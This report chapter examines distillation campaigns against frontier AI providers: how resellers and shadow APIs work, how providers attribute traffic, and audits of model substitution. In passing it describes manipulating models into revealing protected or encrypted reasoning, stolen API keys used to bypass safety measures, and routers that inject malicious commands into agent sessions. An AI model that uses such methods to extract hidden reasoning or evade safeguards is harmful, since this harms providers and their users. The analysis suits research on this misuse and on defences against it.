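The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes Google's best-known case, an older and smaller campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini show its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Because the prompts covered many kinds of task in languages other than English, Google thought somebody wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning for those languages. Google says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning.

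Android Authority's *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026) reported that Google did not publish the number of accounts or the dates, and declined to name suspects. Google attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, a broader group than the Chinese laboratories in Anthropic's reports. This group may well include small firms and academics who wanted a specialised model.

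More recently, Google's concern seems to have turned to Chinese AI firms. On 2 December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) summarised an article in The Information, a technology news site, which cited two unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Google DeepMind. They said Google was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. AIAIAI.FYI labelled the story a rumour, and its summary gave no counts.

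OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, says that operators manipulated the company's models into revealing protected reasoning. OpenAI encrypts this reasoning and sends it to the customer's software as a block that the customer cannot read. The operators found a way to make a model write out the block's contents in plain text. OpenAI says that they did not break the encryption or get into its databases, and that it has since fixed the weakness.

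The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests of the relevant type from more than 4,000 users, about four each. It then found related prompts across a group of more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped them all by 28 July.

Sixteen thousand requests is a small number compared with Alibaba's alleged campaign. They could still be valuable, since Zhang and colleagues needed only 10,000 full reasoning traces to improve a small student model considerably. But OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, gave no success rate. The operators could therefore have obtained anywhere from almost no traces to many thousands.

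OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but did not say how many of the 15,000 users were in it. It said it did not know whether all the operators belonged to one group. "Associated with" could include people Moonshot did not employ, and OpenAI did not say that Moonshot's managers had ordered the work. In July, Moonshot had denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

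Some of the activity may have been unrelated to any laboratory. Independent security researchers tested a closely related weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI saw its first low-volume attempts in the same weeks. It has not said whether it excluded such tests from its figures, though they are very unlikely to account for thousands of users in two days.

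The weakest part of the case is the link between the core and Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no technical grounds for the link. When he asked, OpenAI said it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

### How providers put a name to the traffic

Before a provider can accuse a company, it must show that a group of accounts has a common operator or user and connect that person to the company. Linking the accounts to each other is much easier, because the provider can compare thousands of accounts in its own records.

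Payment records can help link accounts. If one card pays for fifty accounts under fifty names, the accounts are almost certainly connected. Timing can also link accounts. Anthropic saw DeepSeek's accounts start and slow down together, as they would if one program were distributing the requests. However, that program might belong to a reseller, whose software would produce the same pattern for any large customer. Shared payments have the same limitation when the reseller pays.

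Network addresses can help with both steps. Two accounts that use the same unusual relay may have the same operator. Anthropic used this method to link the reseller's account behind the pox-virus application to a banned group of accounts. An address registered to a company's own office would connect the traffic to that company. Operators use relays to hide such addresses, so the provider often depends on a mistake, such as a single login without the relay. Anthropic cites matching addresses as one basis for its February accusations but has not published the addresses.

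The most specific evidence Anthropic claims to have is request metadata, which is information sent with a request in addition to the prompt. It might include the name and version of the software that sent the request, or an identifier for the user. Anthropic says that metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. If this is correct, the traffic is hard to attribute to an unrelated reseller. Anthropic also needs the content of the requests to show what the traffic was for.

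The content of prompts can reveal users' plans and reasons. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees switched to other models specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards, which Anthropic could hardly know unless it had read their reasons somewhere. It also says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Engineers who ask a model for help with such work describe their plans to its provider. This may be how Anthropic learned which Qwen models Alibaba was training, though it has not said so.

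Product launches provide a weaker check. In MiniMax's case, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. The traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which is consistent with a laboratory wanting the best available model to learn from, but ordinary customers also switch quickly when a better model comes out. The match with MiniMax's plans would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had published the dates of the traffic.

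Reports from other providers can add evidence that is missing from one company's logs. Anthropic says that partners saw the same actors on their own platforms in some of the February cases. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. In September, both Anthropic and OpenAI accused Moonshot of extracting hidden reasoning by similar means in July.

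This agreement makes the accusations more credible, though the reports are only partly independent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about distillation, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV. If one company tells another which addresses and names to look for, the second may find the same traffic and accept the first company's explanation of it. All three also compete with the companies they accuse.

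Outsiders can check very little of this. MiniMax's product plans, the release dates of new models and the profiles of Moonshot's staff are public, but the traffic and metadata that supposedly match them are not. Customers cannot see each other's payments, timing or network addresses. A journalist can confirm that two providers named the same company, but not that they had separate reasons for doing so.

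Anthropic publishes more detail when it accuses other kinds of offender. In the same September report, it listed web domains, a network address and the names of mobile apps for the dating-app operation, so that anyone could look up who had registered them. It gave no such details for the distillation cases. Publishing them might show the operators which parts of their networks to replace, which is presumably the sort of security reason OpenAI had in mind. A provider could avoid that problem by showing its logs to an independent examiner under a confidentiality agreement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has described doing so in these cases.

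### Stolen keys in a court case

On 19 December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of using stolen API keys to enter its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models to businesses. The case did not involve distillation. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* listed claims including computer fraud, racketeering and breaches of copyright and trademark law. The court unsealed the case in January 2025, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*.

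Tech Monitor reported that the defendants had allegedly collected keys that Microsoft's customers had exposed publicly, changed what the service would do and sold access to others. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into the tools' makers, suppliers and users. Buyers received detailed instructions for producing forbidden material, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

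In February 2025, Microsoft asked to name four of the defendants in its *Proposed Amended Complaint*. The four alleged developers lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names.

A legal complaint is one side's account and does not prove its claims, but it commits the accuser to specific allegations against specific people under a case number. The defendants can answer those allegations, and if the case goes far enough, each side can demand documents from the other. An accusation in a company report or a letter to senators carries none of these obligations. When keys are stolen, the real customer can also provide evidence from outside the provider, by comparing the bill with its own records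 and identifying the requests it never made.

The lawsuit supports the claim that people were stealing and reselling access to frontier models by 2024, but Microsoft did not allege that an AI developer was among the buyers. Its case also depended on keys that belonged to someone else, so the legal position would be different for a laboratory that opened accounts under false names and paid for them.

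## Resellers, aggregators and other intermediaries

Chinese laboratories generally reach Claude through resellers, according to Anthropic, and the resellers create many of the false accounts. These accounts also carry requests from programmers, students and small companies who have no plans to train a model. Some intermediaries keep the conversations that pass through them, so a laboratory can buy a model's answers without querying the model itself.

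### From the customer to the provider

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai wants Claude to fix some code. She signs up with a reseller, pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and receives a key for the reseller's server. Her coding program sends its request to that server. The reseller's software picks an account from a pool and forwards the request to Anthropic from a country that Anthropic serves. The answer comes back by the same route, and the reseller deducts the price from her balance.

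When a programmer uses Claude through a reseller, Anthropic sees the text of her request, the account in the reseller's pool that sent it and the network address of the reseller's server. It doesn't see her name, location or payment unless she mentions them in the prompt. She receives an answer, a model name and a token count, but the reseller controls all three, so she cannot confirm that the answer came from Claude.

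The reseller sees the most, because its server decrypts each request before encrypting it again and sending it to Anthropic. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), an intermediary in that position can copy secrets out of the text and alter the commands that a model sends to the customer's software. Altered commands are especially dangerous for people who use agents, because an agent may run them on the customer's computer. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers, which found that nine inserted malicious commands and eighteen misused keys or passwords that passed through them.

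Access often passes through a chain of intermediaries. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), which draws partly on informal conversations, describes a market where account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk and supply them to resellers. Some resellers sell to smaller resellers, who repackage the access for individual buyers. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that almost nobody runs the whole chain and that most participants never deal with each other directly. A ban therefore removes some accounts but leaves the merchants and customers in place.

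Starting a reselling business takes little technical work. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that many resellers run on a few open-source programs. These programs also have lawful uses. Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised Matt Lenhard's investigation of the market, notes that a company can use them to spread requests across its own keys.

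### Four kinds of intermediary

Resellers, aggregators, cloud platforms and partners with zero data retention can all send the same request to a provider's model. They differ in whether the provider has agreed to the arrangement and in what the provider can see.

| Intermediary | Has the provider agreed? | What the provider sees | Who else can keep the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised reseller | No | Pool accounts under false or borrowed names | The reseller |
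| Lawful aggregator | Yes | The aggregator's account, or the customer's own key | The aggregator |
| Cloud platform | Yes | Little or nothing on some platforms | The platform, within its contract |
| Partner with zero data retention | Yes | The partner's account, but no stored conversations | The partner |

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of a "shadow API" as an unauthorised service that sells access to closed models with its own credentials, serves regions that the models' providers exclude, and doesn't disclose how it reaches the provider. The paper identifies 17 such services. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed before the paper was finished.

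A lawful aggregator publishes its routes and operates as a registered company, so a provider that objects to some of its traffic knows whom to contact. *KeyPooling* (2026) estimates that one such aggregator, OpenRouter, handled about 2% of the world's monthly language-model tokens in May 2026.

The boundary is less clear for a small business that buys from another intermediary. An AI practitioner told the Chinese news outlet Tech Planet that Google and OpenAI sell wholesale to authorised local companies, which then supply aggregators and developers at a markup. If this is right, access first sold with the provider's permission can pass through several companies before one sells it in a place or manner that the provider forbids, and the last buyer may have no way of knowing that this has happened.

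Lawful partners with zero data retention can still carry traffic that the provider would have stopped. The platform for virus researchers that Anthropic banned in May 2026 had used a service with zero data retention to hide the content of its users' requests. Anthropic says those users continued to reach Claude through such partners after the ban.

### Why people buy from resellers

Most buyers have ordinary reasons for using a reseller. Qian found that they include professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists. To buy from Anthropic directly, a person in China needs a foreign phone number and an overseas bank card with a matching billing address. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also asked some users for an identity document and a live photograph. A reseller's customers avoid these requirements and usually pay one yuan for tokens that would cost a dollar from Anthropic.

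The trade is fairly open. *Free tokens for sale*, by Okta, a company that sells identity-checking software, describes Chinese-language offers on messaging services, underground forums and the code-sharing site GitHub. These appear to outnumber English-language offers. Chinese rules require AI services to register and pass a security assessment, but most resellers skip both steps. Qian thinks the Chinese government has little interest in keeping developers away from American models.

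Qian also cites Singapore's use of Claude, which was the highest per person in the world in April 2026, as a sign of Chinese traffic. It could be, but Singapore's wealth and many technology companies could also explain the high use.

Bulk collection is hard to detect among these customers. An account in a reseller's pool might send a physics question, a rental contract and a broken program within the same minute. If a laboratory's software adds a few requests to each of several thousand such accounts, no single account appears to be used to collect training data. Anthropic says the reseller's account behind the pox-virus grant application exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Even after the provider recognises a reseller, it has to separate the laboratory's requests from those of other customers.

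OpenAI described similar disguises in a memo to the US House committee on China in February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, the company said an internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. OpenAI also mentioned networks of unauthorised resellers and "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences.

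In the published account of the memo, "router" could mean either a lawful aggregator or a reseller, and Bloomberg reported no number of accounts or requests. An engineer at DeepSeek might use an American model through a router for everyday programming, as many other Chinese engineers do. OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically is better evidence of distillation than the use of a router, though automatic collection has other uses, such as comparing models.

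### How a flat subscription becomes cheap tokens

Resellers can undercut the provider partly because the same tokens can cost far less through a subscription than through the API. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested how much a subscriber could use a monthly plan before reaching its limits. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* reports that a fully used $200 Claude plan yields tokens that would cost about $8,000 through the API, while ChatGPT's $200 plan yields about $14,000 worth.

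Suppose a reseller buys one $200 Claude plan and divides it equally among 20 customers. Each gets tokens worth $400 at the metered price, enough for about 4,500 of the nine-cent exchanges used earlier, with Fable 5.2. If the reseller charges one yuan per dollar of metered value, each customer pays 400 yuan, or about $57 at seven yuan to the dollar. The reseller takes in about $1,140, which leaves about $940 after the plan's price for servers, replacement accounts and profit.

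The reseller recovers the price of the plan after selling $1,400 worth of tokens, less than a fifth of the allowance. An account in constant use would reach that point in just over five days. If the provider took a week to find and ban the account, the reseller would still make a profit, unless the ban led to a refund claim or some other cost.

These numbers are rough. SemiAnalysis ran its tests in June 2026, before Fable 5.2 came out, and a subscription may allow less use of a newer and more expensive model. Nobody could use $8,000 worth by typing questions, though a reseller's software could come close.

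Anthropic has closed the gap for some customers. In May 2026 it replaced its flat per-employee price for businesses with an access fee plus metered use, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*. The old price only worked if most employees used a small part of their allowance, and software agents use far more than people. But SemiAnalysis found the large gap in the $200 plan a month later.

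A bulk collector would pay $88,000 for a million short exchanges with Fable 5.2 through the API, but about $12,600 through a reseller charging one yuan per dollar of API usage. If SemiAnalysis's figure held for Fable, eleven fully used subscription plans could supply all of them in a month for $2,200. The spending caps discussed earlier are less effective against this because they apply to metered accounts. Subscriptions have their own usage limits, but those allow far more use per dollar.

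Besides shared plans, Qian lists free trial credits, other people's unused allowances, and discounts for companies and universities as sources of cheap tokens. Willison adds customer-service chatbots, which outsiders can use to access the underlying model for free. Stolen cards and keys cost the reseller almost nothing, though Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from them.

Victims of theft can face large bills. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for charges he had not authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud.

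Very low prices are weak evidence that a reseller sells its customers' conversations. Qian argues that a reseller who charges 10% or even 5% of the official price must also be making money from those conversations. This was reasonable under the older rule of thumb, which Tom's Guide also reports, that a $200 plan yields about $2,000 of use. Each dollar's worth of use then costs the reseller ten cents, so selling at 10% earns nothing. If the plan yields $8,000 of use, each dollar's worth costs two and a half cents, and even the 5% price leaves a profit. However, some Chinese developers told Qian that the conversations were the real source of profit.

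### What outside audits found

A reseller can also save money by sending the customer's request to a cheaper model and returning the answer under the expensive model's name. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested for this between September and December 2025. They found 17 services through code published with research papers and tested three popular ones. (Qian reports that 17 were audited.) They requested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each of the three, making 24 combinations of service and model.

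The main test was fingerprinting, in which a program sends each service a fixed set of questions, compares the answers with those of known models, and identifies the closest match. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. In three more, the advertised model was the closest match, but the answers were unusually far from its normal ones.

To check the fingerprint's reliability, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built six services, three honest and three that secretly substituted another model. The test wrongly flagged 3% of the honest results and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that error rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm, so chance is a poor explanation for eleven flagged services.

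In four of the eleven mismatches, the fingerprint matched a small open model from another developer. In two, it matched a version of DeepSeek's model without reasoning when the customer had paid for reasoning, and in one it matched an older DeepSeek model. In the other four, it matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller who wanted to cut costs would have little reason to make that substitution, so those four may be errors in the fingerprint or in the seller's routing.

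Fingerprinting can also misidentify the substitute model. For two services that offered GPT-5, the closest match was a GLM model with only nine billion parameters. But their answers scored just two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, much better than expected from a model that small. The services may have been using a stronger model that wasn't on the researchers' reference list.

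A service can supply the right model and still perform worse than the developer's own API. All three services passed the fingerprint test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model scored only about 37% on a medical exam through each of them, compared with 84% through Google's API. The researchers suspect that the sellers turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The three scores were so close that the services may have shared a supplier, but the data don't establish this.

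A newer audit covers more services and more recent models. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 intermediaries that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the genuine version answered correctly and cheaper models tended to get wrong. They asked each intermediary and the official API every question five times, then compared the scores.

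Seven of the ten intermediaries that charged less than the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The worst intermediary answered 41% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, while Anthropic's own API answered all of them correctly. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 7% of the time, so the link between low prices and poor answers is plausible but unproven. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no such link among their 24 cases.

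A flag in this audit does not show that the seller substituted a model. One of the flagged services that charged full price appeared to add a coding program's instructions to every request, which alone could have lowered its score. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of service and model 11 to 18 days later, seven gained or lost a flag. Six services had a flag both times.

A pass is even less informative. The researchers mixed real answers with a cheaper model's, and the test caught every mixture in which Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Opus 5. But when GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Astra, the test caught only 4% of the mixtures. A seller who occasionally substitutes a closely related model would usually go unnoticed.

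Wu and colleagues also found that five intermediaries reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. For one question, OpenAI reported 36 tokens, while three of the intermediaries each reported about 4,400. The sellers may have added hidden instructions to the prompt or inflated the count. The researchers could compare the account balance with the reported use at only one of the five, and it charged for the extra tokens.

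Switching accounts can raise a customer's bill even when the reseller counts usage honestly. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, and a coding program resends much of the same text at every step. If the reseller moves the conversation to another account, the discount disappears. Qian notes that an outsider can hardly tell this from deliberate overcharging.

Neither audit covers the resellers that allegedly supply Chinese laboratories. Wu and colleagues tested only services with English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal, while Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested three services with models that are now more than a year old. Both audits found false labelling, but how often it happens among sellers who trade in yuan is unknown.

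### Substitution and the value of the data

If a reseller substitutes other models for Claude, a developer that pays for a million Claude answers as training data may receive some from GLM or Qwen, which it could have generated itself for less. Those answers can still be useful, since Raoof and colleagues found that an open GLM model was a better teacher than OpenAI's Codex. But the developer would overpay for them and might wrongly credit Claude for any improvement.

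A laboratory can protect itself better than an ordinary customer. It can run tests like those above on a sample before it buys, and discard code that fails to run, but it can do little about a seller who substitutes only a small share of the answers.

Requests that a reseller diverts to another model never reach Claude, so they do not inflate the totals that Anthropic published. However, a laboratory's records could contain more supposed Claude answers than Anthropic supplied.

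The conversations that resellers save are also limited as training data because providers now rarely return the full reasoning that helped student models most. The customers' messages may be worth more than the model's replies. They contain a wide variety of real tasks, often with the customer's corrections, and the training experiments showed how much a developer gains from new tasks. Several of the companies that Anthropic accuses already had such tasks from their own customers.

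### Moonshot and DeepSeek: forwarding customers' requests

Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi models. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests, nearly all of them to Claude Opus. It used a reseller's network of 5,380 false accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

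That comes to about 56 requests per account in ten days, or fewer than six a day, and many people send a chatbot more than that in a morning. The requests also came from real people with unrelated problems, so neither their number nor their content would have made any one account look unusual.

Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and ran them through software that extracted Claude's reasoning for training. Forwarding would also have given customers answers from a stronger model and let Moonshot use fewer of its own chips to serve them. The 30,000 requests a day are about an eighth of the average of 250,000 exchanges a day that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot between May and July. Anthropic has not said how many of the rest were forwarded.

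DeepSeek's alleged method was more selective. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for signs that the customer was using a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which can also run on other companies' models. It then tagged those customers and forwarded requests from some of them to Claude Opus. This would have given DeepSeek long, practical programming sessions, which are useful for training agents and expensive to invent. Anthropic doesn't say how many of DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July began as customer requests.

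Anthropic hasn't explained how it knows that customers received Claude's answers. It could not have seen this happen on Moonshot's or DeepSeek's servers, but it could have inferred it from the requests, because a chat program normally resends the earlier conversation with each new message. If a request contains Claude's first answer followed by the customer's response to it, the customer must have read that answer.

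Outsiders might also have noticed if they had run the fingerprint tests that researchers use on resellers against Kimi, but only while Moonshot was forwarding requests, and only if a large enough share of the test questions went to Claude. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with Astra, substitution went undetected about half the time when a tenth of the answers came from another model, even a much weaker one.

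### Xiaomi: replaying finished conversations

Xiaomi allegedly used its own MiMo models to answer customers, saved the full exchanges, and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests through over 1,500 accounts and found no sign that Xiaomi had shown Claude's answers to the customers.

In this process, Claude turned long, untidy conversations into shorter examples, rebuilt the software projects that customers had been working on, graded answers, and wrote both sides of new conversations between a developer and a model. Xiaomi could use the rebuilt projects for reinforcement learning, since a student model can attempt the same task in them many times.

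Much of the material came from customers who reached MiMo through third-party routing services. Xiaomi had offered one model, MiMo-V2-Pro, free for a trial period, which it later extended. Most of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending, and on that basis Anthropic says its investigation "suggests" that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect conversations. The timing is consistent with that purpose, but companies often give away a new model to attract users, and Xiaomi may have decided only later to use the conversations.

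### SenseTime and MiniMax: buying and collecting transcripts

Anthropic says that SenseTime got training material from data vendors, including transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude that third-party applications or routing services had recorded and sold. In May, Qian had reported that Chinese developers believed such sales took place but that nobody had verified them. Anthropic's account adds a named buyer, but it does not name the vendors or give the number of transcripts, and it includes no invoice or sample that an outsider could check.

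A purchase of this kind would be almost invisible in a provider's records, because the original users asked the questions for their own reasons, perhaps months earlier, and the buyer never needed an account. Anthropic may have learned of this one because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software. A more careful buyer would leave no such trace, so counts of exchanges attributed to laboratories miss some of the answers that laboratories obtain. Banning the buyer's accounts would not recover the transcripts it already holds.

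MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company that doesn't disclose any connection to MiniMax. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created the service to collect conversations for training.

The evidence for that purpose is circumstantial. A reseller might leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily buy them elsewhere, and the worked example above shows that reselling can be profitable on its own. Anthropic did not name the shell company, explain how it established the ownership, or describe any conversations moving from the service into MiniMax's training data. If Anthropic published the name, journalists could at least look for the owner in company registers.

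### The people whose conversations were passed on

The forwarded and replayed conversations contained names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords. One person, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse footage of a single individual from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. An engineer building a system for a large state-owned company revealed internal code and live credentials from several Chinese firms. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests that exposed credentials for a Russian government database, and requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau.

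In Xiaomi's case, the personal data belonged to hundreds of users writing in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic has no indication that Americans were among them, but people in the United States and Europe commonly use the routing services involved. If a customer chose MiMo through one of those services, a single conversation could have passed through the router, Xiaomi, a reseller and Anthropic. Anthropic's investigation was also part of the exposure, because its investigators read enough of this material to describe it publicly.

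Anthropic says the practices probably broke privacy laws and the laboratories' own terms of service. It doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was forwarding their requests, but says DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that the same conduct by an American competitor would be "a large privacy scandal".

Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, whose story NDTV Profit published as *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment sent outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said the wider accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, but it did not address what happened to the customers' conversations.

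## Universities, research programmes and startup schemes as routes

AI providers may offer students discounts, researchers free credits, and young companies credits and higher limits. Resellers want these accounts because the tokens they resell then cost them less. Qian found that university discounts were one source of cheap tokens in China.

Four things could count as misuse of academic access. Someone may falsely claim to be a student or researcher. A real researcher may pass access or the model's answers to a company without telling the provider. A university laboratory may train its own model on answers from a provider's model. Academics may publish a collection of answers, which any developer can download.

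### False students, researchers and founders

The main evidence for these routes is a single sentence from Anthropic. In February 2026 the company said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations, which it called "the pathways most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts." It did not say how many accounts came through them, so they could have supplied most of the 24,000 false accounts in the same announcement or only a few hundred.

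The sentence may also cover more than distillation. Scammers and ordinary resellers want cheap accounts too, so a scheme could attract a lot of fraud without supplying many accounts to AI developers.

Anthropic's September account of the distillation campaigns mentions stolen cards and keys but no student, research or startup scheme. This may be because the stricter verification worked, because resellers found ordinary accounts easier to open, or because Anthropic left the detail out.

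Someone could cheat the student and startup schemes in obvious ways, since a university email address may keep working after its owner graduates and a startup can exist only on paper. Security research programmes are a less obvious source of cheap tokens. They may appeal because approved researchers can ask about hacking techniques that a model would refuse to discuss with other customers.

### How much research credits buy

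OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in API credits in 2025. The table shows how many short exchanges or long answers that amount and two larger ones would buy at the price of Anthropic's Fable 5.2. A short exchange costs nine cents, as in the earlier example. A long answer has 6,100 tokens, the average length of R1's traces in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

| Credits | Short exchanges | Long answers | Grants needed for 16 million short exchanges |
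|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 11,400 | 4,100 | 1,400 |
| $20,000 | 227,000 | 82,000 | 70 |
| $100,000 | 1.1 million | 410,000 | 14 |

One small grant would therefore buy about two-thirds of the exchanges in Lù and Reddy's training set, and two would buy all of them. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that DeepSeek's first efforts probably took a few accounts and a few thousand samples. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, inferred this from DeepSeek's own paper, without account records. If he is right, a single research grant could have covered a collection of that size.

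The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February were far larger. Sixteen million short exchanges would cost $1.4 million, and the real exchanges were probably longer. Lambert estimated 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, which would cost $6 million to $16 million at Fable's output price. Some of those tokens were presumably input, which costs a fifth as much, and the campaigns used older models. Even so, a developer would have needed more than a thousand small grants, and anyone reviewing the applications would probably have noticed.

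But each account in a large pool may be used very little. Anthropic's February totals average 667 exchanges per account, worth about $59 at Fable's prices. Xiaomi's alleged campaign averaged about 270 per account, worth $23. Such an operator needs thousands of ordinary-looking accounts with small allowances, and student accounts would suit that much better than research grants.

A laboratory would also save little money by faking a research application, because a Chinese reseller that charges one yuan per dollar of use would sell it the equivalent of a $1,000 grant for about $143. The application would take time and leave a name and a project description on file. Its main advantage is that the answers would come from the real model, while a reseller's customers cannot be sure which model they are using.

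### Researchers who share their access

Suppose a doctoral student receives credits for a project on mathematical reasoning and also works part-time for an AI company. The student sends the provider thousands of problems and later gives the company a copy of the answers. A stricter identity check would find nothing wrong because the student's name, university and project are all genuine, and the traffic would look normal because the project requires that many problems.

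There is no documented case of a rival developer using a named research partnership in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused companies by name but have not identified a grant holder, joint laboratory or university partner that helped those companies. CNAS lists six kinds of organisation in the supply chain for distillation, and universities are not among them.

The closest public example is a reseller described in the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). The reseller claimed more than 20,000 customers and advertised that several doctoral students in the United States were backing it. The committee took this to mean that the students helped run the service. An affiliated blog had also published records of OpenAI accounts registered through the networks of Yale and Columbia universities.

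A network record shows where a connection came from, but not who made it. A student on campus or someone with remote access to the university's network could have opened the accounts. The records do not show that the accounts were student or research accounts, or that either university knew about them. The committee did not trace any of the reseller's traffic to a company's training data, and it had not confirmed whether the providers knew about the service.

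Universities and companies often work together openly, and a provider can approve a joint project if it knows who will use the model's answers. To catch a hidden partner, the provider would have to ask about outside employment and funding when it awards credits, and the applicant could still lie.

### University laboratories that distil

OpenAI directly but briefly accused universities in its February 2026 letter to the House committee. Mahmood quotes OpenAI as saying it had seen activity consistent with distillation from "several major Chinese LLM providers and some university research lab[s]." In that phrase, "Chinese" describes the companies but may not apply to the universities. The passage doesn't name the laboratories or give the number of accounts or exchanges.

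*OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (The Deep View, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the activity would be "highly beneficial" for creating competing models. Someone could use the answers that way, but a university group studying how models solve mathematics problems might collect exactly the same material and never train anything on it.

Google's phrase, "researchers seeking to clone proprietary logic", is vaguer still, since it could also cover independent security specialists or company employees.

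The House Select Committee on China found another reseller whose website listed Tsinghua and Peking universities among its customers, along with Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The website also advertised training by distillation as a main use of the service. This is weak evidence that either university distils, because the claims are the reseller's own marketing and the two universities have tens of thousands of students and staff who might want an American model for programming or translation.

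Some academic researchers publish their distillation work. Muennighoff and colleagues, several of them at Stanford University, described exactly how they collected their reasoning traces from Gemini. The Deep View quotes OpenAI as being concerned about "imitation frontier AI models", which few university laboratories have the computing power to build.

A university can still help a company without selling anything, by publishing the weights of a distilled model. The company can then build on that model or train another on its answers. CNAS similarly says that Chinese developers can distil from one another once one of them has learned from an American model. A published university model matters more for a specialised skill, at which a small model might be unusually good, than for general ability, where companies already have much stronger models.

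### Published collections of answers

In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a small model trained on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The examples cost less than $500 to collect. The researchers published them but prohibited commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms barred customers from developing competing models.

Researchers at Cornell University, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere have also published users' conversations with ChatGPT. They offered free access to anyone who agreed to share their chats, and in 2024 they released about a million of them as WildChat. The resellers that allegedly sell transcripts collect much the same material without telling their customers.

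Other scientists can use these collections to check the original results, or to study what people ask chatbots and how often the answers are wrong. However, a developer can also download them without opening an account with the provider, so the provider has no traffic to detect and no account to ban.

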